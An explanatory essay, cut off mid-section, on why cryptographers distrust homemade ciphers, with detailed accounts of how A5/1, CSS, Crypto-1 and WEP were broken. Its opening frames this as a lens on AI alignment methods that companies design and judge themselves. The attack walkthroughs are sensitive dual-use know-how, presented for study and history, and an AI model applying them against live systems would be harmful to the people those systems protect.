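# The rule against homegrown cryptography and what it implies for AI alignment methods built inside companies

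## What the rule against homegrown cryptography says

"Don't roll your own crypto" is cryptographers' advice to people who build software not to protect real data with an encryption scheme they designed themselves. When outsiders examined homemade schemes, they usually broke them, and the designers had usually noticed nothing wrong. Ordinary testing does not help much, since a weak scheme scrambles a message and restores it just as smoothly as a strong one. Zimmermann (1991) wrote in *Beware of Snake Oil* that people can tell when their spreadsheet software is wrong, but the output of a weak cipher looks as good as the output of a strong one. Zimmermann created PGP, a free program for encrypting messages and files, and had once designed a bad cipher himself.

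In artificial intelligence, alignment means getting a system to pursue what its developers intend, and an alignment method is a technique meant to do that. In one common method, people read pairs of answers from a language model and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the first is then trained to give answers that the second scores highly. A method is bespoke if the organisation that deploys it also designed it and did most of the judging. AI companies do much of their alignment work this way. Do their methods deserve the distrust that cryptographers show towards homemade ciphers? And what should a company do if, unlike a programmer who needs a cipher, it has no better-tested alternative? The answers depend on what the rule covers and why cryptographers hold to it.

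### Ciphers, keys and attacks

A cipher is a procedure that uses a key to turn readable text (plaintext) into unreadable text (ciphertext) and back. The key is a short, replaceable secret, and designers intend the whole cipher's security to depend on it. Ciphers are primitives, the basic components of cryptography. Other primitives include digital signature schemes and hash functions, which condense a file of any length into a short fingerprint. A protocol is a set of rules that combines primitives to do a job, such as protecting a wireless network.

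Cryptanalysis is the search for ways to defeat a cryptographic design. Analysts count the steps an attack takes and write the number as a power of two, because each extra bit of key doubles the number of keys to try. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998) reported in *Crypto-Gram* that an eavesdropper could undo the encryption in RapidRemote, a 1990s program for controlling an office computer from elsewhere, by trying 256 values, or 2^8. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government recommended for commercial use, has 2^56 keys, about 72 quadrillion. By 1997 Zimmermann was warning that special-purpose machines could search through them all. Current ciphers commonly have 2^128 keys or more, far more than any search could try.

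A break is an attack that takes less work than the designers claimed any attack would need. Suppose a cipher has 128-bit keys and its designers claim that no attack is faster than trying every key. An attack that takes 2^100 steps is a theoretical break. Nobody can run it, but the designers were wrong about their own cipher, and later analysts may well improve the attack. A practical break is an attack that someone can run.

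A large number of keys does not make a cipher strong. In simple substitution, where each letter of the alphabet always stands for some other letter, there are 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 possible keys, roughly 2^88. The mathematician Claude Shannon calculated in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) that about 30 letters of English ciphertext are enough to leave a single plausible solution. People solve these ciphers by hand, starting with the most common letter instead of searching through the keys.

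### A homemade cipher worked by hand

Beginners who write their own encryption often use an operation called XOR, which compares two bits and gives 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. Applying the same key twice restores the original, so one short program both encrypts and decrypts. Computers store each character as a byte, which is eight bits, and the table shows each byte as a two-digit number in base 16. The message is "ATTACK AT NINE", and the key is the word KEY, repeated to match the message's length. The table shows the first ten characters.

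| Text | A | T | T | A | C | K | space | A | T | space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text byte | 41 | 54 | 54 | 41 | 43 | 4B | 20 | 41 | 54 | 20 |
| Key letter | K | E | Y | K | E | Y | K | E | Y | K |
| Key byte | 4B | 45 | 59 | 4B | 45 | 59 | 4B | 45 | 59 | 4B |
| Ciphertext | 0A | 11 | 0D | 0A | 06 | 12 | 6B | 04 | 0D | 6B |

An eavesdropper sees only the bottom row, but that row gives away the length of the key. The byte 0A occurs at positions 1 and 4, 0D at positions 3 and 9, and 6B at positions 7 and 10. The gaps are 3, 6 and 3, all multiples of three, because a repeated letter produces a repeated byte whenever it meets the same part of the key. (In a longer message some repeats are accidents, and the analyst looks for the spacing that predominates.)

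Next, take two ciphertext bytes that share a key byte, say the first and the seventh. Write p for a text byte and k for the key byte they have in common:

(p₁ XOR k) XOR (p₇ XOR k) = p₁ XOR p₇

The key has cancelled out, since anything XORed with itself gives zero. This leaves the XOR of two pieces of ordinary English, and English is full of patterns. Here, 0A XOR 6B is 61, the same result as XORing 41 (the letter A) with 20 (a space). In the standard character code, XORing a capital letter with a space gives the same letter in lower case, and 61 is the code for "a". An analyst would guess straight away that one of the two characters is an A and the other a space.

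With a longer message, the rest of the attack is routine. Every third character was encrypted with the same key byte, so the analyst splits the ciphertext into three strands, tries all 256 values on each, and keeps the value that produces letters in the proportions of English. This takes 768 trials, while searching all three-byte keys would take 2^24 (about 16.8 million). A longer key adds little protection. The designer might advertise 2^128 possibilities for a sixteen-byte key, but the strand-by-strand attack takes only 16 × 256, or 2^12, trials if each strand has enough text for letter counts.

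An analyst who already knows part of the message can skip even that work. Such known plaintext is common, because letters open with greetings and computer files with fixed headers. XORing the first six ciphertext bytes with the word ATTACK gives KEYKEY. Charles Babbage, the Victorian designer of mechanical computers, recalled in his 1864 memoir that as a schoolboy he could usually find a cipher's key from a few known words. MacTutor's *Charles Babbage and deciphering codes* reprints the chapter.

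The repeated key is far older than computers. Its pencil-and-paper form, which shifts letters along the alphabet, is called the Vigenère cipher. Plan 28's *Babbage as code breaker* (2013) reports that a Bristol dentist named John Thwaites announced it as his own invention in 1854. Babbage pointed out that it was about three centuries old, Thwaites challenged him to break it, and Babbage did so without publishing the method. Friedrich Kasiski, a German officer, found the solution independently and published it nine years later.

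The sequence of key bytes combined with the text is called the keystream, and a cipher that works this way is a stream cipher. Respectable stream ciphers expand a short key into a long keystream that an outsider cannot predict. Their users must never use the same stretch of keystream twice, because doing so allows the cancellation shown above.

When he was at college in the early 1970s, Zimmermann devised a cipher that he believed even government agencies could not break. It added a stream of pseudorandom numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value by a fixed rule, to the text, so that counting letters would not help an attacker. Years later he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks, set as a homework exercise in elementary codebreaking. An attacker who knows a little of the original text can recover part of the stream, and the rule inside an ordinary random-number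 generator is simple enough for an analyst to work out the rest. When he later questioned the makers of commercial encryption packages about their proprietary fast ciphers, he usually found a variation on his college scheme.

### Where the rule comes from

Two older ideas feed into the rule, one about secrecy and the other about self-deception.

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist who taught German in Paris, supplied the idea about secrecy. In 1883 Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, complained that French scholars were recommending ciphers for war that a moderately experienced codebreaker would solve in under an hour. He told of a War Minister who received an enciphered telegram one Sunday, did not have the key, and asked a staff officer to try without it. The officer had the text within hours. (He was, luckily, the Minister's son.)

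Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. The first is that it be unbreakable in practice, if not in mathematical theory. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and may fall into enemy hands without harm. He meant secrecy of the tables, codebooks and devices, and expressly excluded the key. He reasoned that too many people hold the equipment and that the enemy may capture it in any engagement. The third requirement is that correspondents can change the key at will. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, think that readers often forget this requirement, though the principle makes little sense without it. An army can replace a lost key without replacing its equipment, which it would have to do if it had relied on a secret design and lost it.

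Under the principle, designers should assume that the enemy has the design, but they do not strictly have to publish it. Kerckhoffs went further and urged the ministry to accept only methods that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

Shannon stated the principle as the assumption that "the enemy knows the system being used". He conceded that codebreakers often do not know it, but argued that the assumption is realistic in the long run because a user must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually. He also argued that hiding the type of cipher adds very little. The type can be treated as part of the key, so hiding which of three types was used at most triples the number of possibilities the attacker faces.

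The idea about self-deception appears in the same chapter of Babbage's memoir. He observed that nearly everyone who dabbles in ciphers, himself included, is convinced that he can make one nobody else can solve, and that cleverer people are more firmly convinced. He and Davies Gilbert, a president of the Royal Society, once compared the ciphers that each thought impenetrable and discovered that they had invented the same one, which made both of them more confident. Many years later, Babbage noticed a weakness while explaining the design to a friend, and he solved a test message within a couple of days. The two men's agreement had been no evidence that the cipher was secure, because neither had seriously attacked it.

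Schneier gave this idea its modern wording in a 1998 memo to amateur designers. He wrote that any beginner can design an algorithm "that he himself can't break", and that the leading experts can do no more than that on their own. Making one that nobody else can break after years of trying is hard, and he saw no way to establish that someone has done it except years of attack by the best analysts. In 2004 the writer Cory Doctorow named the remark Schneier's law and extended it from ciphers to security systems of any kind. Schneier's 2011 post *Schneier's Law* credits Babbage with the general idea but notes that Babbage was describing overconfidence, while Schneier was objecting to people who offer their failure to break their own cipher as evidence that it is strong. That inference is as bad for an expert as for an amateur, though an expert who has broken many other designs has at least shown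 that his failure to break one means something.

### What the rule forbids, and to whom it speaks

The rule allows people to invent cryptographic designs, but not to rely on one in a live system until capable people other than its designers have tried hard to break it and failed. Schneier granted in the same memo that even amateurs sometimes design strong ciphers. The blog post *You absolutely SHOULD roll your own crypto* recommends building ciphers as a way to learn, but tells most readers never to put the results into production.

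The advice to engineers building products is blunter. "Never invent your own primitives or protocols", wrote the security researcher Steven Bellovin in *Doing Crypto* (2014). Engineers who follow this advice can still make mistakes. *Actually, You Are Rolling Your Own Crypto*, by Galois, a company that does security research, points out that they still have to choose among published algorithms, use them correctly and usually fit them into a protocol. For example, one widely used way of running the standard cipher AES requires a number that must never be used twice with the same key. A single repetition can reveal the messages and a good deal of information about the key. Galois therefore recommends using the largest ready-made component that does the job, because it leaves the fewest choices to get wrong.

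The advice for researchers is different. Schneier (1999), in *Cryptography*, wrote that new designs belong first in academic papers, then in demonstration systems, and in products only once cryptographers trust them, which can take five to ten years for an algorithm. He advised aspiring designers to begin by breaking other people's ciphers. Brian Snow, a senior cryptographer at the US National Security Agency (NSA), similarly told Zimmermann in 1991 that he would never trust an algorithm from someone who had not first spent a long time cracking codes. When Zimmermann remarked that practically nobody in commercial cryptography would qualify, Snow agreed and said this made the NSA's job much easier.

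Some cryptographers dislike the slogan. Closure's *Roll your own crypto, then smoke it* (2021) recounts a podcast debate in which Filippo Valsorda argued that the people it targets ignore it, and that it mostly serves as gatekeeping. Thomas Ptacek thought things could be worse without it, and took it to mean that any system with serious cryptography should get steady design input and review from actual cryptographers. Valsorda's objection concerns how well the slogan works on its audience, so it is no reason to trust unreviewed designs more.

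### Unreviewed designs, secret designs and careless code

People call a system homegrown for different faults, which need different fixes. Schneier illustrated how differently designers work with three products that a company could choose from in the late 1990s to build a private network over the internet. A committee had been developing IPSec in public since 1992, with outsiders proposing, breaking and repairing parts of it. Microsoft had designed its Point-to-Point Tunneling Protocol internally, with its own authentication protocol, hash functions and method of generating keys, all of which were badly flawed. Users learned of the flaws in the summer of 1998, when Schneier's firm published an analysis. A company named TriStrata claimed to have a superior new algorithm but declined to explain how it worked, saying a patent was pending.

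Microsoft's design lacked review, and TriStrata's was secret as well. Secrecy makes outside review harder, but a design can have one fault without the other. A government agency may keep a cipher secret after its own analysts have attacked it for years. Zimmermann objected to one such NSA algorithm because nobody outside could know whether it was secure, but that doesn't show it was weak. Publication does not guarantee review either. Schneier warned that algorithms from unknown authors on internet newsgroups would not get a second glance. Secrecy can be fixed by disclosing the design, at least to competent outsiders, but review requires people willing to spend months attacking it.

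Writing one's own code for a sound public design is a separate mistake. RSA is a published and heavily studied method of encryption, yet Bellovin noted that an attacker can recover the private key from a careless RSA program by timing its replies. Even overwriting a key after use can fail, because a compiler (the tool that turns source code into a running program) may delete the overwriting step as useless. The safer choice is a well-made library that many others use. Such libraries have serious bugs too, and Bellovin had two notorious ones in mind as he wrote, but he judged that most programmers would make at least as many mistakes on their own. He accepted the risk of having everyone depend on the same code, provided that people watch it closely.

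The designers of the best-known failures, including the ciphers in early digital mobile phones, DVDs and transit cards, kept their designs secret and did not get broad outside review. These cases are strong evidence against doing both, but weaker evidence about how much of the harm came from secrecy and how much from the lack of capable people looking for faults.

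## Three secret ciphers and how they were broken

The ciphers in those phones, DVDs and transit cards were A5/1, the Content Scramble System (CSS) and Crypto-1. All three are stream ciphers that generate their keystream with linear feedback shift registers. These registers are fast and cheap to build into a chip, but they provide no security on their own. The designers of each cipher added something to compensate, but in each case it was too little.

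### The linear feedback shift register

A shift register is a row of cells that hold one bit each. At each step, the bits move one place to the left, the leftmost bit is output, and a new bit enters at the right. In a linear feedback shift register, the new bit is the XOR of the bits in certain cells, called taps. The example below has four cells, with taps on the two leftmost, and starts at 1000. The first new bit is 1 XOR 0, which is 1, so the register becomes 0001.

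| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register | 1000 | 0001 | 0010 | 0100 | 1001 | 0011 | 0110 | 1101 | 1010 |
| Output | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

After fifteen steps the register has gone through every pattern of four bits except 0000 and is back at 1000. A register full of zeros stays that way, since XORing zeros gives zero. With well-chosen taps, a register of n cells runs through 2^n − 1 patterns, so one with 48 cells produces about 281 trillion bits before it repeats. The output also looks random, with eight ones and seven zeros among the fifteen bits here.

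An eavesdropper can nevertheless predict all of it from a short sample, because four output bits in a row are the contents of the register. If steps 4 to 7 produced 1, 0, 0, 1, the register held 1001 at step 4, and the eavesdropper can run it forward from there. Hiding the taps helps little, since eight output bits are enough to work them out. Scattered bits also work. If the starting bits are a, b, c and d, the fifth output bit is a XOR b and the eighth is a XOR b XOR d. Every later bit is also an XOR of starting bits, which is what "linear" means here. Each known bit therefore gives a simple equation, and computers solve hundreds of such equations almost instantly.

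To prevent this, a designer has to add something nonlinear. A5/1 moves its registers irregularly, CSS adds the outputs of two registers as ordinary numbers, and Crypto-1 passes some cells through a filter function. Most of the attacks below assume the attacker has recovered a stretch of keystream from known plaintext.

### A5/1 and mobile phone calls

Most of the world's mobile phones in the 1990s and 2000s ran on GSM, a digital standard designed by European telephone engineers. The cipher A5/1 encrypts the radio link between a handset and the network. Nohl and Krißler (2009), in *Subverting the security base of GSM*, date the security system to 1987. The industry kept the design of A5/1 secret, along with that of A5/2, a weaker related cipher meant for export.

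An outline of A5/1 leaked in 1994. In 1999 Marc Briceno worked out the exact designs of A5/1 and A5/2 from an ordinary GSM telephone, and the GSM organisation confirmed that they were correct. By then about 130 million customers in Europe were using A5/1 and another 100 million elsewhere were using A5/2, according to *Real Time Cryptanalysis of A5/1 on a PC* (Biryukov, Shamir and Wagner, 2000).

A5/1 has three registers, of 19, 22 and 23 cells, and outputs the XOR of their leftmost bits. One cell near the middle of each register serves as its clocking bit, and at each step only the registers whose clocking bits match the majority move. If the clocking bits are 1, 0 and 1, the registers of 19 and 23 cells move and the one with 22 cells stays still. A register stays still only when both other clocking bits differ from its own, so it moves three-quarters of the time. If all three registers moved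 at every step, the output would be a linear function of the 64 starting bits, and an eavesdropper could solve for them.

A call travels in frames, one every 4.6 milliseconds. For each frame, the phone sets the registers to zero and XORs in the 64 bits of the key, followed by a public 22-bit frame number. It then runs the registers for 100 steps and discards the output. The next 228 bits are the keystream, 114 for each direction of the call.

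A 64-bit key should force an attacker to try up to 2^64 possibilities, but Briceno discovered that ten of the bits were always zero in every deployed version, which leaves 2^54. Ross Anderson and Michael Roe had proposed one quicker method than trying them all, which was to guess the 41 bits in the two shorter registers and derive the other 23 from the output. That takes about 2^45 steps, or more than a month on a PC for each key.

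Biryukov and colleagues did most of the work before the call. A5/1's registers hold 64 bits in total, so the cipher has only 2^64 internal states. An attacker can store many of these states on disk, indexed by the output each one produces, and then use the output to recognise any stored state the phone passes through during the call. For a good chance of a match, the number of stored states times the number of states in the call has to reach about 2^64. The largest disks of the time could hold about 2^35 states, and a two-minute call provides about 2^22, so the product is about 2^57, roughly a hundred times too small.

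One flaw in the cipher is the position of its clocking bits, which makes it easy to construct states whose output begins with a chosen 16-bit pattern. The attacker can store only these states and consult the slow disk only when the pattern appears, about 71 times in two minutes. Without this flaw, the attacker would have to test about 65,000 states to find each one worth storing.

The other flaw comes from the irregular movement, which allows several states to lead to the same next state. Some states therefore have many possible predecessors and others have none. In a sample of 100 million states, Biryukov and colleagues found that about 85 percent could not occur after the 100 discarded steps, while a few could be reached from more than 26,000 starting points. They chose to store states that could be reached from many starting points, 12,500 on average, compared with 177 for a state picked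 at random. With these choices, the expected number of matches in a two-minute call was 0.61, which gives roughly an even chance of success.

Once the attacker finds a match, he runs the registers back to the beginning of the frame, removes the effect of the frame number, and reads off the key. The computation takes about a second. A variant needs only two seconds of the call but takes several minutes. Biryukov and colleagues tested both, but ran only a sample of the long preparation. They also assumed that the attacker already had the keystream, without explaining how he would get it. This is a large assumption, because he would have to know exactly how two minutes of speech had been digitised.

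*Instant Ciphertext-Only Cryptanalysis of GSM Encrypted Communication* (Barkan, Biham and Keller, 2003) showed that an eavesdropper could break GSM encryption without knowing any of the conversation. GSM phones add redundant bits to each message before encrypting it, so that the receiver can repair errors caused by radio noise. If a phone simply sent every bit twice, XORing the two encrypted copies would cancel the message bit and leave the XOR of two keystream bits. GSM uses a more complex code, which on one control channel expands 184 bits to 456. Every encoded message on that channel satisfies 272 relations of this kind, and each gives the eavesdropper an equation that involves only the keystream.

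Barkan and colleagues also found a way round A5/1. Most handsets also supported A5/2 so that they would work abroad, and a phone used the same key for both ciphers. A5/2 was very weak: Ian Goldberg and David Wagner had announced an attack of about 2^16 steps within months of Briceno's work, and the 2003 version recovered the key in less than a second from a few dozen milliseconds of encrypted signal. An attacker with a radio could pose as the network, tell the phone to use A5/2, and recover the key that protected its A5/1 traffic. GSM gave the phone no way to check that the network was genuine. The same attack worked against A5/3, a stronger cipher that the industry had just standardised, so replacing A5/1 would not have protected traffic while phones still accepted A5/2.

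None of this produced a tool that the public could use. Hardware kept getting cheaper, and *A Real-World Attack Breaking A5/1 within Hours* (Gendrullis, Novotny and Rupp, 2008) described a special-purpose machine that found A5/1's internal state in about seven hours from 64 bits of keystream. *Breaking GSM with rainbow Tables* (Meyer, 2011) recounts that two engineers at a chip company announced in 2008 that they could do it in 30 seconds with $200,000 of equipment. According to Nohl and Krißler, someone also computed a set of tables in 2008 but never released them, and intelligence agencies commonly had their own A5/1 crackers.

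Karsten Nohl wanted a public demonstration that would push operators to upgrade, and he and Chris Paget presented one in Berlin in December 2009. Volunteers had computed rainbow tables for the cipher. To build one, a program starts each chain from a random value and applies the cipher repeatedly, each time to the previous result. It stores only the two ends of each long chain and recomputes the middle when a lookup requires it, which saves an enormous amount of disk space. LXer reported that the work took 40 ordinary PCs a few months, and that the finished tables filled two terabytes and circulated over BitTorrent. Stevenson (2010), in *GSM eavesdropping*, explained that the tables covered only the 16 percent of states that survive the 100 discarded steps, a weakness Biryukov and colleagues had measured ten years before. By the summer of 2010 Nohl was showing a program named Kraken that,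 he said, used the tables to find a key within seconds. The lookup still needs a little known keystream, which an attacker can get from the predictable control messages that networks send.

| Attack on A5/1 | What the attacker needs from the call | Time to find the key | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000, longer sample | 2 minutes of known keystream | About 1 second on a PC | About 2^48 steps; two 73-gigabyte disks |
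| 2000, shorter sample | 2 seconds of known keystream | Several minutes on a PC | About 2^48 steps; four 73-gigabyte disks |
| 2003, longer sample | 5 minutes of encrypted signal | Real time on one PC | 140 PCs for a year; 22 disks of 200 gigabytes |
| 2003, shorter sample | 8 seconds of encrypted signal | Real time on 1,000 PCs | 5,000 PCs for a year; 176 disks of 200 gigabytes |
| 2009, public tables | Some known keystream | Seconds, by Nohl's account | 40 PCs for a few months; 2 terabytes |

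The figures for 2003 are calculations for attacks that Barkan and colleagues did not build.

### The Content Scramble System and DVDs

The film and electronics industries used CSS to stop people copying DVDs. According to Wikipedia's *Content Scramble System*, the DVD Forum designed it and it was introduced around 1996. Manufacturers could obtain the specification only under licence.

Nobody had a licence to make a DVD player for Linux. *Cryptography in Home Entertainment* explains that the licensing body refused Linux developers because they publish their source code, so Linux users who wanted to watch DVDs had to work out how the encryption worked themselves. In late October 1999 a Norwegian fifteen-year-old, Jon Johansen, released DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. An anonymous contributor also posted source code for the cipher to a mailing list for people writing a Linux player.

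Frank Stevenson, a programmer who had never seen the official documents, analysed that code and published an attack within days. On 30 October he described the attack in *More on CSS* (1999) as already a few days old. The description here follows his fuller account, *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (1999), which appeared on 8 November.

The key has 40 bits, a length chosen to satisfy American export rules. Sixteen of them go into a register of 17 cells, and the other 24 go into a register of 25. The designers set the remaining cell in each register to 1 so that neither could start with all zeros and get stuck. Each register moves eight steps to produce a byte. The cipher adds the two bytes as numbers, outputs the result, and carries any overflow into the next addition.

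Trying every key would take 2^40 trials, about a trillion. But the two registers never affect each other, and an attacker who knows six bytes of keystream can exploit that:

1. He guesses the starting contents of the smaller register. One of its 17 bits is fixed, so there are 2^16 possibilities, or 65,536.
2. He runs that register to get its first three bytes and subtracts them from the first three keystream bytes. If the first keystream byte is 90 and his guess produces 60, the larger register must have produced 30. If the second keystream byte is 16 and his guess produces 240, the larger register must have produced 32, because 240 + 32 is 272, which is 256 too many, and the cipher carries a 1 into the third byte.
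3. Those three bytes, together with the bit that the designers fixed, determine the contents of the larger register.
4. He runs both registers for three more bytes and compares the sums with the rest of the known keystream. A wrong guess passes this test by accident about once in 2^24 times, so usually only the right one survives.

The attacker does not have to guess the larger register, so its 24 bits of key add almost no work. The attack on the repeated word KEY likewise tested one part of the key at a time.

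The way CSS handled keys allowed another attack. Each disc has its own disk key and stores 409 encrypted copies of it, each under a different player key. A player decrypts the copy that matches its own key, then checks the result against another value on the disc, the disk key encrypted under itself. Anyone can use that value to test guesses at the disk key without having any of the player keys, which manufacturers had gone to some trouble to protect. Stevenson found a method that takes about 2^25 steps instead of 2^40, and his 450-megahertz Pentium III recovered a disk key in under 18 seconds.

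Stevenson doubted whether CSS deserved to count as a serious cipher. Even before his analysis, other people had found disk keys by trying all 2^40 possibilities, so the short key was already a practical weakness. *DVD Encryption Broken* (Schneier, 1999) points out that DVDs would have been vulnerable even with a strong cipher, because every player has to contain a key, and anyone who takes apart a software player can find it. CSS is therefore good evidence that its designers produced a poor cipher, but weaker evidence that outside review would have prevented the copying.

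### Crypto-1 and the MIFARE Classic card

The MIFARE Classic is a contactless card made by NXP, formerly the semiconductor division of Philips. It was used for London's Oyster card and the Dutch OV-chipkaart, and to open doors in many offices and government buildings. In 2008 about 200 million were in use, about 85 percent of the contactless smart card market by NXP's figures. The company designed the card's cipher, Crypto-1, and kept it secret for about 14 years. The cipher existed only as circuits in the card and reader chips, so outsiders had no software to reverse-engineer.

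Nohl took the chip apart instead, working with Starbug and Henryk Plötz of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. In 2008, they and David Evans of the University of Virginia published the method as *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*. The team dissolved the plastic cards in acetone, which took about half an hour, then polished away the chip's six layers one at a time, photographing each through an ordinary optical microscope. The chip has several thousand logic gates but only about 70 types, so the team identified one example of each type and used software to find the rest. They knew that a cipher with a 48-bit key would need a register of at least 48 cells and several XOR gates, and they found such a group in one corner. Next to it was a circuit with an output and no input, which turned out to be the random number generator. To learn how the key entered the register,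 they changed keys and card numbers and watched which combinations a reader still accepted.

The cipher Nohl and colleagues found takes up about 400 gates, while the smallest version of AES they knew of needs 3,400. Its single 48-cell register shifts at every step, and a filter function combines 20 of the cells into one bit of keystream. They programmed 64 reconfigurable chips to try all 2^48 keys, which took under 50 minutes. Nohl (2008) put the price of such a machine at $100,000.

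The random number generator made cheaper attacks possible. When a card and a reader meet, each sends the other a random number and expects a reply that depends on both the number and the secret key. If the numbers are unpredictable, every exchange is different and an attacker cannot prepare the answers beforehand. The card took its numbers from a 16-cell shift register, which has only 65,535 different values and runs through all of them in 0.6 seconds. The register also returned to the same starting value whenever the card powered up, so the number depended only on how long the reader waited before asking for it. By controlling the timing, Nohl and colleagues got the same "random" number on every attempt. (The reset required extra circuitry. Leaving it out would have been both cheaper and safer.)

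With the number fixed, an attacker can compute the answers for all keys in advance. The full list would take 1,500 terabytes, but rainbow tables reduce this to a few terabytes. The same tables work for every card because the cipher combines the card's serial number with the key using only XOR, so an attacker can easily correct for a different serial number. This cuts the time needed to find a key from hours to minutes, so even bus tickets might be worth attacking.

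Researchers at Radboud University Nijmegen found a much faster attack. They had seen an early presentation of the chip work, which left out parts of the cipher, and recovered those parts by exchanging messages with genuine readers. *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans et al., 2008) describes a programmable imitation card, built for about €40, that let them set a reader's register to any contents. They changed one bit of the register at a time, checked whether the first encrypted bit of the reader's reply changed too, and so found that the filter function takes its input from the odd-numbered cells from 9 to 47.

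The regular spacing is a serious flaw. At any step, the filter uses the bits in the odd-numbered cells. One step later, the bits from the even-numbered cells have moved into those cells, and after another step the original bits are back in odd-numbered cells, two cells further along. Successive keystream bits therefore depend alternately on two separate halves of the register, and an attacker can search each half by itself.

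The attacker begins with the first keystream bit. Of the 2^20 ways to fill the 20 cells, half (2^19, or about 524,000) give the right bit. Two steps later, one new bit has entered this half of the register. It could be 0 or 1, which doubles the number of candidates, but the keystream bit at that step rules out about half of them, so the list stays about the same length. He repeats this until he has used all the keystream bits that belong to this half, then makes a second list for the other half.

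The attacker still has to find which entry in one list belongs with which entry in the other. Comparing every pair would take 2^38 steps. The register's feedback rule gives a shortcut, because each new bit is an XOR of earlier bits from both halves. The attacker works out what each entry contributes to that XOR and sorts both lists by the result, which makes the matching entries easy to find. He then runs the register backwards to the point before the random numbers went in, when it held the key.

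The whole attack took less than a second on an ordinary computer, using about 8 megabytes of memory and no tables. It required one or two attempts to authenticate to a reader, but no genuine card. Garcia and colleagues used this method and a slower one on the real Oyster and OV-chipkaart systems. The slower method needed 4,096 attempts, which took 2 to 14 minutes, and a one-terabyte table that took an afternoon to compute.

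The card also had a fault in how it handled parity bits, the check bits that follow each byte. It encrypted each parity bit with a keystream bit that it used again for the next bit of the message. This cut the number of possible random numbers from 65,536 to 64, which helped an attacker follow the communication from one section of the card's memory to the next.

An attacker who had eavesdropped on a card and a reader could now copy the card or restore its old balance. This did not guarantee free travel, because transport companies also record journeys centrally and look for signs of fraud. Garcia and colleagues left open whether those systems could handle such attacks.

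### NXP goes to court

The Nijmegen researchers planned to present their paper at a conference in Spain in October 2008 and sent it to NXP beforehand. NXP objected and asked a court in Arnhem for an order against Bart Jacobs, the professor who led the group. Computable's *krakers ov chipkaart mogen publiceren* (2008) reported that the judge barred the researchers from speaking about the work while the case was pending. It also reported that NXP had rejected the university's offer to let an arbitrator decide the publication date.

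According to EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip*, NXP argued that publication would help criminals defeat security systems and travel without paying, and would cause considerable damage to the company and to users around the world. On 18 July the court refused the order. It relied on the right to freedom of expression in Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights and held that the publication of scientific research carries great weight in a democratic society. Silicon Semiconductor quotes the ruling as attributing the damage to "the production and sale of a chip that appears to have shortcomings", not to the article.

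NXP's argument about timing had some merit. Its director Fred Rausch, quoted in DutchNews' *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008), said that the company had wanted to prevent large-scale cloning and regretted that the article would appear before it could take further security measures. Operators cannot fix millions of cards by sending out new software, so a detailed paper can put their customers at risk for years. But by then other researchers had announced the outline of the cipher and several of its weaknesses. An order against one university could not have withdrawn that information, and would mainly have kept the customers from learning how bad the problem was.

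### How long the designs lasted

The table below shows how long each cipher was in use before outsiders knew its design, and how long they then took to break it. For A5/1, the figures depend on which events one counts. Counting from 1991, when the first commercial GSM network opened, would shorten the first interval from twelve years to eight. Ending it at the 1994 leak would shorten it further, though the leaked outline contained errors.

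The break of A5/1 also has two plausible dates. Briceno's description appeared in May 1999, and that December Blaze (1999), in *Forthcoming Biryukov/Shamir result against A5/1 GSM privacy algorithm*, passed on Adi Shamir's announcement of an attack that could run on a PC. Nobody could download the precomputed tables for an attack until ten years later. Researchers in 2000 already had the main ideas but lacked the computing power. Stevenson (2010), in *A5/1 breaks with GPU and Rainbow Tables*, estimated that the older attacks would have needed between 100 and 1,000 years of processor time to prepare, while the new project could use graphics cards and cheap terabyte disks.

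*Mifare Cipher Exposed* (2008), from the University of Virginia group, dates the first public announcement about Crypto-1 to 28 December 2007. The Nijmegen group disclosed its own findings in March 2008, seven months before it published the full paper.

These dates cover only what was publicly known. If Nohl and Krißler are right about the intelligence agencies, some attackers were reading A5/1 traffic well before the public could, and the table cannot show how much earlier.

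| Cipher | In use from | Design public | Practical break | Wait for scrutiny | From scrutiny to break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5/1 | 1987 | May 1999 (outline in 1994) | December 1999 (attack announced); December 2009 (public tables) | About 12 years | 7 months to the attack; about 10½ years to the tables |
| CSS | About 1996 | October 1999 | October 1999 | About 3 years | Days |
| Crypto-1 | About 1994 | December 2007 | March 2008 | About 13 years | About 3 months |

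## WEP and the misuse of sound ciphers

Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), the original encryption for Wi-Fi, was a public protocol, though people sometimes list it with A5/1 and Crypto-1 as a failed proprietary cipher. It was part of 802.11, the international Wi-Fi standard, and a timeline from Shanghai Jiao Tong University dates its release to 1997. Anyone willing to pay for the standard could read it.

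WEP's designers used an existing cipher, RC4, which Ron Rivest had designed in 1987. *Weaknesses in the Key Scheduling Algorithm of RC4* (Fluhrer, Mantin and Shamir, 2001) reports that RC4 was a trade secret until it leaked in 1994, and that it later became the most widely used stream cipher in software. The new part of WEP was the way it combined RC4 with a key, a changing number and a checksum, and that combination caused most of the damage.

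### How WEP encrypts a packet

All the devices on a network usually shared one secret key. The standard specified 40 bits because of American export rules, and several manufacturers offered 104. To send a packet of data, a device does the following:

1. It computes a four-byte checksum of the message, called CRC-32, and attaches it to the end.
2. It chooses a 24-bit number, the initialisation value (IV), and puts it in front of the secret key.
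3. It runs RC4 on the combined key to produce a keystream, and XORs the keystream with the message and checksum.
4. It sends the IV unencrypted, followed by the ciphertext.

The receiver reads the IV, produces the same keystream, removes it and tests the checksum. Without the IV, the shared key would give every packet the same keystream, so WEP's designers evidently knew that a stream cipher must never repeat itself. (One manufacturer advertised 64-bit strength by adding the 24 public bits to the 40 secret ones.)

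### Repeated keystreams

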